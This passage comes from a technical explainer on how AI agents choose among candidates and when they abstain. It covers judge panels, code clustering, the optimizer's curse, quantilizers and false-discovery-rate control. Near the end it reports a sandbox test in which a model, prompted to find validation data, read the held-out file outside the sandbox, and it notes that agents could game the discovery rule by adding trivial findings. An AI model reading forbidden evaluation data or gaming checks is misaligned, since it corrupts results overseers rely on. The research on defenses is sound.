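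Li and Hai show that this reversal can occur when judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad candidates than on good ones. It is probably not the usual case, since the average correlations they measured between model families were almost equal (0.60 for bad candidates and 0.58 for good ones), and unanimous answers in Liu's tests were more accurate than the rest. A team can check for it by giving the panel candidates known to be wrong and counting how many it approves unanimously. If this happens often, the team should follow unanimous approval with a different kind of check, such as running the program.

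Basing the required level of agreement on the losses at stake matters more than modelling the correlations in detail. In Li and Hai's test, doing so produced 82% of the total reduction in losses. Adding the measured correlations produced the other 18%, although it changed the best requirement in 41% of cases. Hossain and colleagues tried giving less weight to judges who tend to err together, and found that the best rule depends on which judges share the mistake. They then built a method that picks a rule using a small set of trusted examples. It chose plain majority voting for all eight sets of factual claims tested.

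### Grouping programs by what they do

Two correct programs can look completely different, so a system cannot judge whether they agree by comparing their text. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025), an MIT thesis, compares their outputs instead. A model writes many programs for a task, along with a set of test inputs. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise, it abstains.

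The inputs only have to reveal differences between the programs, so they don't need the expected outputs that ordinary tests include, which the model could get wrong. If two programs disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs will miss the difference 37% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time.

Ravuri tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, using 50 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. The results below cover the 212 problems that have a single correct output for each input.

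| Rule | Share of problems answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random program | 100% | 65% |
| Return one from the largest group | 100% | 49% |
| Require a group of at least 34% | 36.8% | 2% |
| Require a group of at least 57% | 15.6% | none |

The largest group was right on 51% of the problems. Abstaining under the 34% rule removed nearly all the errors but also more than a quarter of those correct answers. This is still worthwhile with the values from the patch example, where a correct program gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9. Answering every problem from the largest group would lose 3.9 per problem, while the 34% rule would gain about 0.3.

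The error rates are probably too optimistic, because Ravuri chose the thresholds on the same problems used to measure them. The strictest rule returned only 33 programs, all correct, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 9%. The thresholds also differ between sets of problems. On HumanEval, whose problems are easier, keeping errors to 2% required a group containing 70% of the candidates instead of 34%. Both models are old, and stronger ones may make fewer scattered errors for the method to remove.

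Ravuri proves that the chance of overestimating a group's share falls exponentially as the number of programs grows. But a large group can still be wrong if most of the programs misread the task in the same way, and Ravuri found that nearly all the confident errors were of this kind. One HumanEval problem asks for a list of integers sorted by the sum of their digits, without explaining how to treat negative numbers. Most programs made the same wrong guess, and generating more would not have helped because the request lacked the necessary information. After Ravuri added a sentence saying that the first digit of a negative number counts as negative, the model solved the problem with high confidence.

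## Picking the highest-scoring candidate

A system can't always group candidates by what they do. Two research summaries, for example, may both be good without having a sentence in common. For such tasks, a system usually has a model score every candidate and uses the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection. Every score contains some error, and a candidate is more likely to be chosen if the error raises its score.

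### Why the winner is worse than its score

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. It arises even if the scoring method is right on average for every candidate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, but its true value is no higher than the best candidate's. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own. The best candidate's scoring error averages zero, so the winner's score is too high on average unless the best candidate always wins.

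Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score is then too high by 0.85 on average with three candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between candidates reduce this error because the best one wins more often. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time, and the winning score is too high by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 but published a correction (2007) after a reader found an error in their simulation.

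An error that affects every candidate's score equally does not change the ranking. If a judge overrates all 200 patches by the same amount, the same patch still ranks first. But that patch may now score above the threshold for acting when it shouldn't, so shared errors can make the agent wrong about whether to abstain even when they don't affect which candidate it picks.

### Correcting the score before comparing it with the bar

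Suppose the true quality of 100 candidates averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of that score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8.

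In general, if quality has variance *σ*² and the scoring error has variance *e*², the best estimate of the quality of a candidate with score *s* is

*m* + (*s* − *m*) × *σ*² / (*σ*² + *e*²),

where *m* is the average quality in the pool. This is Bayes' rule applied to normally distributed quality, and statisticians call it shrinkage because it moves every score towards the average.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner |
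|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Adding candidates still improves the winner's quality in this example, but only by half as much as it raises the winning score. The correction for a given score does not depend on the size of the pool. A score of 3.5 implies a quality of 1.75 whether the system wrote one candidate or a thousand. The overstatement grows with the pool only because larger pools produce higher winning scores.

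Suppose a candidate is worth using only if its expected quality is above 2. The winner's score of 3.5 is well above 2, but the corrected figure is 1.75, so the system should abstain. If the scoring errors are equally large for all candidates, shrinkage never changes their order. It can only change whether the system uses the winner, so a system that always uses the winner gains nothing from it.

When some scores are more reliable than others, shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose one patch scores 3 on a quick check whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 2 on a careful check whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second patch is the better choice.

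Ben-Haim objects that users of this method may not know the probabilities it requires. If the standard deviation of true quality is 0.5 instead of 1, for example, a score of 3.5 implies an expected quality of only 0.7. One way to estimate this standard deviation is to score every candidate twice and treat the variation that repeats as variation in quality. However, a judge that overrates long patches will do so both times, so the estimate will count this bias as quality. To detect the bias, a team has to compare scores with real outcomes, such as whether patches kept working after release.

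Scoring the winner again on fresh data also removes the optimizer's curse, provided the new score is right on average for the kind of candidate that wins. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how this can fail. They studied methods that assign refugees to cities by predicting where each person will find work, and that also use predictions to estimate the benefit. In a simulated population where no method could do better than random assignment, the usual evaluation still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published studies of real refugees.

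Many researchers try to prevent false gains by training one model to make the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues prove that large ones are still possible, because both models can make the same systematic mistakes. For the same reason, the winning patch's new score should come from hidden tests or a trial run rather than a second AI judge with the same biases.

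### Systems that keep changes to themselves

The optimizer's curse can build up when a system selects repeatedly. Some AI systems try to improve by rewriting their own instructions, testing the new version on a set of examples and keeping it if it scores better. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen, a family of openly available language models. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system scored them on a fixed set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

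The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Hu and Tang planned and recorded their main experiment in advance. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on items not used for selection. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On the task of sorting bank customers' requests, the systems with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 points, but their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

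Starting from a good instruction made the false gains easier to see because it left less room to improve. With 16 items, the reported gains for a newer Qwen model were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other. When GEPA, a program that improves instructions for language models, started from its own best result, the reported gain was 25 points on each task, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

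Because of shrinkage, a positive score may not justify a change. If the true effects of rewrites have mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, and the measurement error has standard deviation *e*, a rewrite's expected effect is positive only if its measured gain exceeds −*μe*²/*s*². This assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Suppose that rewrites lower the true score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 16 items, a realistic value of *e* is 10 points, so the measured gain must exceed 20 points. With 256 items, *e* falls to 2.5 points and the threshold to 1.25 points.

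Under greedy acceptance with 16 items, the highest-scoring of four such rewrites appears to gain 6.5 points on average but actually loses 2.7. Each decision therefore seems to need a stricter rule.

Hu and Tang tried several rules for deciding whether to keep a rewrite. One kept a rewrite only if a significance test showed that its lead was unlikely to be due to chance. Another picked the best rewrite on half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. A third corrected the scores with a formula like the one above, using averages from a pilot run. None beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, systems using the correction finished an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and those using the two halves finished 1.6 behind, although both differences could be due to chance. On a question-sorting task, the significance test lost 7.4 points with one size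 of model and 12.3 with the other.

One reason may be that most of the available improvement came early, and a strict rule with little data can reject a good first rewrite. Greedy acceptance may also become stricter after it accepts a lucky rewrite, because later rewrites then have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

Judging an abstention rule one decision at a time can be misleading. The stricter rules improved isolated decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but the benefit did not carry over to a sequence of decisions on the same items. A stricter rule also can't make up for the limited information in 16 items. Using 256 items raised the real gains by 10.5 and 6.4 points on the question-sorting task, but did not detectably raise them on grade-school mathematics.

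Abstaining may still be useful when errors do serious harm. The experiments measured final accuracy, so missing a 5-point improvement counted as much as accepting a change that lowered accuracy by 5 points. A team that loses nine times as much from a bad patch as it gains from a good one might still prefer a strict rule that results in slightly lower accuracy. Hu and Tang tested only changes to instructions, not changes to code or to agents that act in the world.

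A small audit can give a more accurate estimate of a system's total progress, whatever rule the system uses to accept changes. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 items that they had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. The audit removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred items. Using the audit items for later selection would also bias any further estimates based on them.

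### When more candidates make the answer worse

In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's true quality kept rising as the pool grew. More attempts can do harm under a pass-or-fail check because the tasks still without a passing answer are harder. When candidates are scored instead, more attempts can lower accuracy even on a single task.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers are each normally distributed, with different means and standard deviations. For large *n*, the highest of *n* scores from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. The group with the higher mean tends to win when there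 are few candidates, but the group with the larger standard deviation wins when there are many, because √(2 ln *n*) is then large.

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out. The turnover is roughly where the two highest scores are equal:

*μ*₁ + *σ*₁√(2 ln *n*) = *μ*₂ + *σ*₂√(2 ln *n*).

Solving for *n* gives

*n*\* = exp((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²)).

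If the means differ by 1, *n*\* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

Accuracy can also fall first and then rise as the number of candidates grows, if correct answers score lower on average but their scores vary more. Even when the highest-scoring candidate eventually tends to be correct, the error rate falls much more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier.

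A falling accuracy means that very high scores have become evidence against an answer. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Score | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| −1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 1.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
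| 5 | 12% |

The highest-scoring of 7 answers typically scores about 2.2 and is 68% likely to be correct. The highest-scoring of 1,000 typically scores about 4.5 and is only a little over 20% likely to be correct. If the acceptance threshold is 60%, the system should accept scores between 0.6 and 3 and reject anything higher. A rule that accepts every score above a cut-off would wrongly accept the highest scores. If the threshold is 90%, the system should always abstain, because no score makes an answer 90% likely to be correct.

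Yano and colleagues tested the theory on pools of 10,000 answers from Brown and colleagues' study of repeated sampling. They scored the answers with six reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall as the number of answers grew.

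They also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. The system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, without knowing which answers are correct. It assumes the group with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the other group is more spread out, the system calculates *n*\* from the fitted values, stops once it has drawn that many answers, and returns the highest-scoring one. It always draws at least 32, because the approximation is poor for small pools. In tests with the reward model that had this problem most often, the rule improved accuracy on problems where extra answers did harm, and it used far fewer answers. It did not improve accuracy where more answers helped.

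The estimate of *n*\* is very sensitive to error. With a mean gap of 1, *n*\* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. The rule also relies on the scores forming two roughly normal groups, with the correct answers in the higher one. If every answer in the pool is wrong, the system can still fit two groups and will treat the higher one as correct. The rule limits how much the system searches but never makes it abstain, so a team would still have to check the chosen answer against the acceptance threshold, using a score whose reliability it has measured on known cases.

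### Selecting more cautiously

A bad score can do more damage as *N* grows because the candidates are more likely to include a rare, harmful one. Suppose each candidate has probability *ε* of producing a certain outcome, such as deleting customer data. Best-of-N can select such a candidate only if at least one of the *N* is of this kind, and the chance of that is at most *Nε*. So best-of-N makes any outcome at most *N* times as likely as it is in a single attempt, whatever the score. If one patch in 10,000 deletes data, the highest-scoring of 100 patches will do so at most 1% of the time, and close to 1% if the score favours such patches.

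Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a related argument to work out how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal selector. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most about

*C*/*N* + *d*√*N*.

Here *C* measures how rare good answers are. If an ideal selector would return a random correct answer and 5% of answers are correct, *C* is 20. The second term contains *d*, the score's typical (root mean square) error on ordinary answers. Selection can make the answers with the largest errors up to *N* times as common, so the average squared error can grow by a factor of *N* and the typical error by √*N*. The first term falls with *N* and the second rises, so a moderate *N* is best. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow at this rate in some cases.

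Their alternative controls the strength of the selection separately from the number of answers drawn. It ignores answers that score below a cut-off and picks at random among the rest, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cut-off. A parameter, *β*, controls how strongly the method favours high scores. A fixed *β* limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more answers cannot push performance below a guaranteed level.

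*β* is hard to choose because its best value depends on *C* and *d*, which the user usually doesn't know. In tests on grade-school mathematics with a small model and a weak reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the cautious method because it used whichever *β* scored highest in each case.

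Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally. They instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its prediction error is larger on answers unlike those it learned from, and the system subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per question.

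| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied difficult reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The small network had learned only from answers to grade-school problems. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. With more answers to choose from, the reward model did more harm than good on the reasoning task, where its accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. A team that found this would do better to discard the score than to correct it.

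The penalty requires training the extra network and roughly doubles the computing needed for scoring, though not for writing the answers. It may also reject good answers that look unusual, such as a new kind of proof. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A simple format filter would also have caught that answer, so it may provide some of the same benefit with less computing.

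Shrinkage estimates how good a candidate is on average, which is the right figure for someone who weighs expected gains and losses and trusts the estimates of quality and error. A penalty for uncertainty subtracts a further amount to protect against errors in those estimates, so the system abstains more often if it keeps the same threshold. As published, neither of the two cautious methods abstains, since each returns an answer even if every candidate is bad.

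### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler way to limit selection, called a quantilizer, in a paper presented in 2016. A quantilizer ranks candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* at 10% and 1,000 candidates, it picks one of the top 100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). The paper's abstract gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The highest-scoring plan might do enormous damage that the score leaves out.

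A quantilizer makes any outcome at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is in a single attempt. An outcome that has probability *ε* per attempt makes up at most *ε*/*q* of the top fraction, even if every candidate with that outcome is in it. With *q* at 10%, a patch that appears once in 10,000 attempts is selected at most once in 1,000. Unlike the limit for best-of-N, this one stays the same however many candidates the system writes. Similarly, if an ordinary candidate does an average harm of *h* that the score does not reflect, the selected one does at most *h*/*q* on average.

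*When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that quantilizing produces the highest average score of any method that makes no candidate more than 1/*q* times as likely. In the example where quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-10 selects candidates with an average quality of 1.09. Picking at random from the top 10% of a large pool gives 1.24, but requires generating many more candidates. Both methods make any outcome at most ten times as likely. Best-of-100 gives 1.77, but it can make a rare outcome up to 100 times as likely.

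The limit can also tell a system when to abstain. Suppose that abstaining is worth 0 and an ordinary candidate does an average hidden harm of 0.05, on the same scale as quality. Subtracting the largest possible harm from the average quality gives a value that the system can count on, on average:

| Pick at random from | Average quality | Largest average harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
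| All candidates | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Top 15% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 5.00 | −3.12 |

Picking from about the top 15% of candidates is best. If the average harm of an ordinary candidate is above 0.28, no fraction has a positive guaranteed value, and the system should abstain if a guarantee is required.

The limit doesn't help when the bad outcome is already common. If 95% of patches are wrong, multiplying that by ten gives a figure above 100%, so every selected patch could be wrong. The limit also helps little when the outcome is so harmful that even a small chance is unacceptable. To use the limit, a team needs to know how rare the outcome is, and confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 candidates with no bad outcomes. That measurement no longer applies if a malicious instruction or a cheat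 copied from another agent later changes what the generator writes.

Repeated use weakens the protection further. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one bad outcome over 1,000 independent decisions. The problem is worse when an agent chooses each step of a plan separately. If it picks each of ten steps from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be normally. Choosing once from the top 10% of complete plans limits the factor to ten, but the agent then has to write many full plans before taking the first step and can't freely adjust them as it learns more.

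## Accepting many findings from one batch

A research agent that proposes 2,000 hypotheses can accept every one that passes a test, whereas an agent fixing a bug needs only one patch. Suppose that 40 of the hypotheses are true, and that each experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and, when there is no effect, reports one 5% of the time. On average, 32 true hypotheses and 98 of the 1,960 false ones pass, so about three quarters of the accepted findings are false.

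Whether this list is useful depends on what the team does with it. Suppose a true finding is worth 10. If the team repeats every experiment, using resources worth 1 each time, and each repeat shows whether the finding is true, the list is worth 320 − 130, or 190. If the team publishes the findings as they are, and each false one does 10 units of harm, the list is worth 320 − 980, or −660. A team that plans to publish without repeating the experiments needs a list with far fewer false findings.

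### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Most statistical tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Accepting every hypothesis with a p-value of 5% or less means accepting about 5% of the false ones, however many there are.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, a hypothesis needs a p-value of 0.000025 or less, and the chance of even one false finding is at most 5%. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. For *m* hypotheses and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

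1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 5% / *m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below that limit.
4. Accept the *k* hypotheses with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

Suppose ten tests give the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.09, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
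|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | accept | accept | – |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | accept | accept | – |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | accept | – | – |
| 6 to 10 | 0.09 to 0.8 | 0.030 to 0.050 | – | – | – |

The limits come from an estimate of how many findings are false. A cut-off of 0.018 accepts at most 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false hypotheses on average, which is 4.5% of the four accepted. A cut-off of 0.03 accepts up to 0.3, or 6% of five, which is too high. The method uses the largest *k* whose p-value meets its limit, so it can accept a smaller p-value that exceeds its own. If the third p-value were 0.016, for example, the method would still accept it because the fourth meets its limit.

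For the 2,000 hypotheses, if the test errors are normally distributed, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts on average about 7 true hypotheses and fewer than one false one, while Bonferroni accepts about 3 true ones. To the team that publishes, the Benjamini–Hochberg list is worth about 65 and the uncorrected list −660. But the team that repeats every experiment would do better with the uncorrected list, which is worth 190 to them, than with the Benjamini–Hochberg list, which is worth about 62. A strict limit makes sense only when false findings would do more harm than the missed true findings would do good.

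Benjamini–Hochberg also requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026, *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*). The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works for any kind of dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 8.2 for 2,000. It would accept only the first of the ten hypotheses.

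### Why the list must sometimes be empty

When no p-value meets its limit, the agent should abstain by returning an empty list. If all 2,000 hypotheses are false, any non-empty list is 100% false, while an empty list counts as having no errors. The false discovery rate then equals the chance that the list isn't empty, so a method that keeps this rate at or below 5% must return an empty list at least 95% of the time in this case. An agent that always reports its ten best hypotheses can't guarantee this.

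### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values before any finding can be accepted. An agent usually tests one hypothesis at a time and uses each result to choose the next. It may not know how many tests it will run, and it may have to act on a finding before it has the other results.

Online methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes the first of them, which Foster and Stine published in 2008, as a form of investment. The agent starts with a budget of permitted error, spends some of it on each test, and earns some back with each discovery. A later method, LORD, gives most of the reward to the tests that come soon after a discovery. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, illustrates it with five possible improvements to a program that classifies wines:

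| Test | p-value | LORD limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | accept |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | – |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | accept |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | – |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | – |

The limit rises about ninefold after the first discovery. The second p-value would pass an ordinary 5% test but is still far above the limit. Without discoveries, the limits keep shrinking.

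The standard proofs for LORD assume independent p-values, although *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to some positive dependence. An agent can easily violate independence by using the same dataset to choose and test its hypotheses. E-values are more flexible. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the claim that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The agent can multiply the e-values from successive experiments, use earlier results to choose the next experiment, and stop at any time, as long as each new bet is fair given what the agent has already seen.

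This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. One common formula turns a p-value *p* into the e-value 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and a single experiment needs a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20.

For a batch of *m* hypotheses, a method called e-BH finds the largest *k* for which the *k* largest e-values are all at least *m*/(*k* × 5%), then accepts those *k* hypotheses. With 2,000 hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 40,000, while ten findings need at least 4,000 each. The guarantee holds however the e-values depend on each other.

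The online version, e-LOND, requires the *t*th hypothesis to have an e-value of at least

1 / (5% × *γ*ₜ × (*D* + 1)),

where *D* is the number of discoveries so far and the *γ*ₜ are weights, chosen in advance, that add up to at most 1. With weights of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), the first hypothesis needs an e-value of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if the agent has found nothing, or 440 if it has made four discoveries. With weights like these, the agent should test its most promising hypotheses first. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts this method to trials that can add new treatments at any time.

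### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built e-values into POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. One agent takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2", and derives something measurable that should hold if the hypothesis is true. It sees a dataset's column names but not the data. A checker discards tests that have little to do with the hypothesis, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis.

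For ZAP70, the first test found nothing, which halved the total from 1 to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047. The final total was 30.78, which fits the formula if the third test counted as a p-value of 1. With a 10% limit on errors, POPPER needs a total of at least 10, so it accepted the hypothesis.

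On three sets of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false ones and 58% to 64% of the true ones. With a traditional method of combining p-values, it accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones. Without its relevance checker, it accepted 30% to 34% of the false hypotheses about genes, because a test of something irrelevant can succeed whether or not the hypothesis is true. Nine biologists who did the same work had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long, though nine people are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy. The models are now old, and the weakest one, Claude Haiku 3.5, accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set.

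POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, and Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work. If POPPER accepted 10% of false hypotheses and 60% of true ones, the batch of 2,000 would yield 24 true findings and 196 false ones, so 89% of its accepted hypotheses would be false. A team with a batch that large could pass the final e-values to e-BH instead of comparing each one with 10.

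Sargsyan's system controls the false discovery rate across hypotheses. It runs every test through a program that also updates the LORD budget, so the agent can't run a test without it being counted. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, accepting every result with a p-value below 5% gave a false discovery rate of 41% and found 64% of the true effects. LORD cut the rate to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true effects.

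The budget works only if the p-values are valid. When Sargsyan tried the system on the wine data, a common but invalid test, which treated 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent, gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of the five changes. These were low enough to pass even LORD's limits. A valid test gave p-values from 0.125 to 1, and the system accepted none of the changes. One of the rejected changes does help on this data, but the samples were too small to show it. On a larger dataset, the system accepted all three real improvements and rejected both useless changes.

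P-values also become meaningless if the agent's code reads the data reserved for testing its work. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox in which the validation file doesn't exist while that code runs. To test it, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was, rewarded it only for accuracy and instructed it to load any validation data it could find. All 99 working programs read the file outside the sandbox, and none could read it inside. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file. The main system doesn't use the sandbox yet, and the sandbox can't hide public data available elsewhere.

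The most recent of these systems, DISCO, looks for patterns in the behaviour of AI models, such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) first tested five existing methods in which a language model questions another model and reports apparent patterns. Averaged over the tasks, between 40% and nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. When the team used half of each method's questions to test its findings with e-BH, the share of false patterns fell to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries.

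Part of that loss comes from fixing the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, since e-BH requires stronger evidence when that number is high. DISCO instead applies e-BH to the number it has tested. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis, sends the target model a batch of questions and updates the hypothesis's e-value. It stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches 50, falls below 0.99, or has been updated three times. The number of hypotheses tested could then depend on the results, which would break the usual guarantee. In its basic form, DISCO limits this by showing the agent that picks hypotheses only the rough range of each e-value and hiding what the target model wrote. The table gives averages for the text tasks.

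| Method | Patterns reported | Confirmed on 100 new questions | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| The same method with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Similar search with a fixed maximum | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% |
| Separate test of each hypothesis, no correction | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% |

(Some real patterns are too weak to show up in 100 questions, so the estimated rate can be lower than the share that failed to replicate.)

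In the last row, the uncorrected method did at least as well as DISCO, so a correction isn't always necessary. But the uncorrected method exceeded its error limit in a simulated search where real patterns were rare. The correction therefore matters most when the base rate of real patterns is low or unknown. Madras and colleagues also caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of questions the agent asked.

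### What the rate does not tell a reader

As with the error rate for merged patches, a false discovery rate of 5% applies to the list as a whole, not to each finding on it. In the example with 2,000 hypotheses, a finding that only just meets the Benjamini–Hochberg limit has about a 12% chance of being false. Its chance of being true is therefore about 88%, which is too low for someone who plans to act on that finding alone with an acceptance threshold of 90%. Its estimated effect is also likely to be too large because of the optimizer's curse.

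The rate also counts trivial and important findings equally, so an agent can make its list longer by testing things that everyone knows. Suppose it adds ten obvious truths, with p-values near zero, to the ten earlier tests. The hypothesis with a p-value of 0.03 now ranks 15th out of 20, and its limit rises from 0.025 to 0.0375, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts it even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. To prevent this, a team can put routine checks and new claims in separate batches, provided it decides on the batches before seeing any results.

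A correction also does not repair bad measurements. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *CADS*, simulated searches for genes that cancer cells depend on, in which a tenth of the readings were falsely high. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg accepted 507 true genes and 301 false ones on average. Their own method, which limits how much any one reading can count and then applies e-BH, accepted 246 true genes and almost no false ones. However, it needs a reliable upper limit on how many readings are corrupt, and Chen and colleagues regard the resulting list as a shortlist rather than a set of facts.

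### When nobody knows how many tests the agent ran

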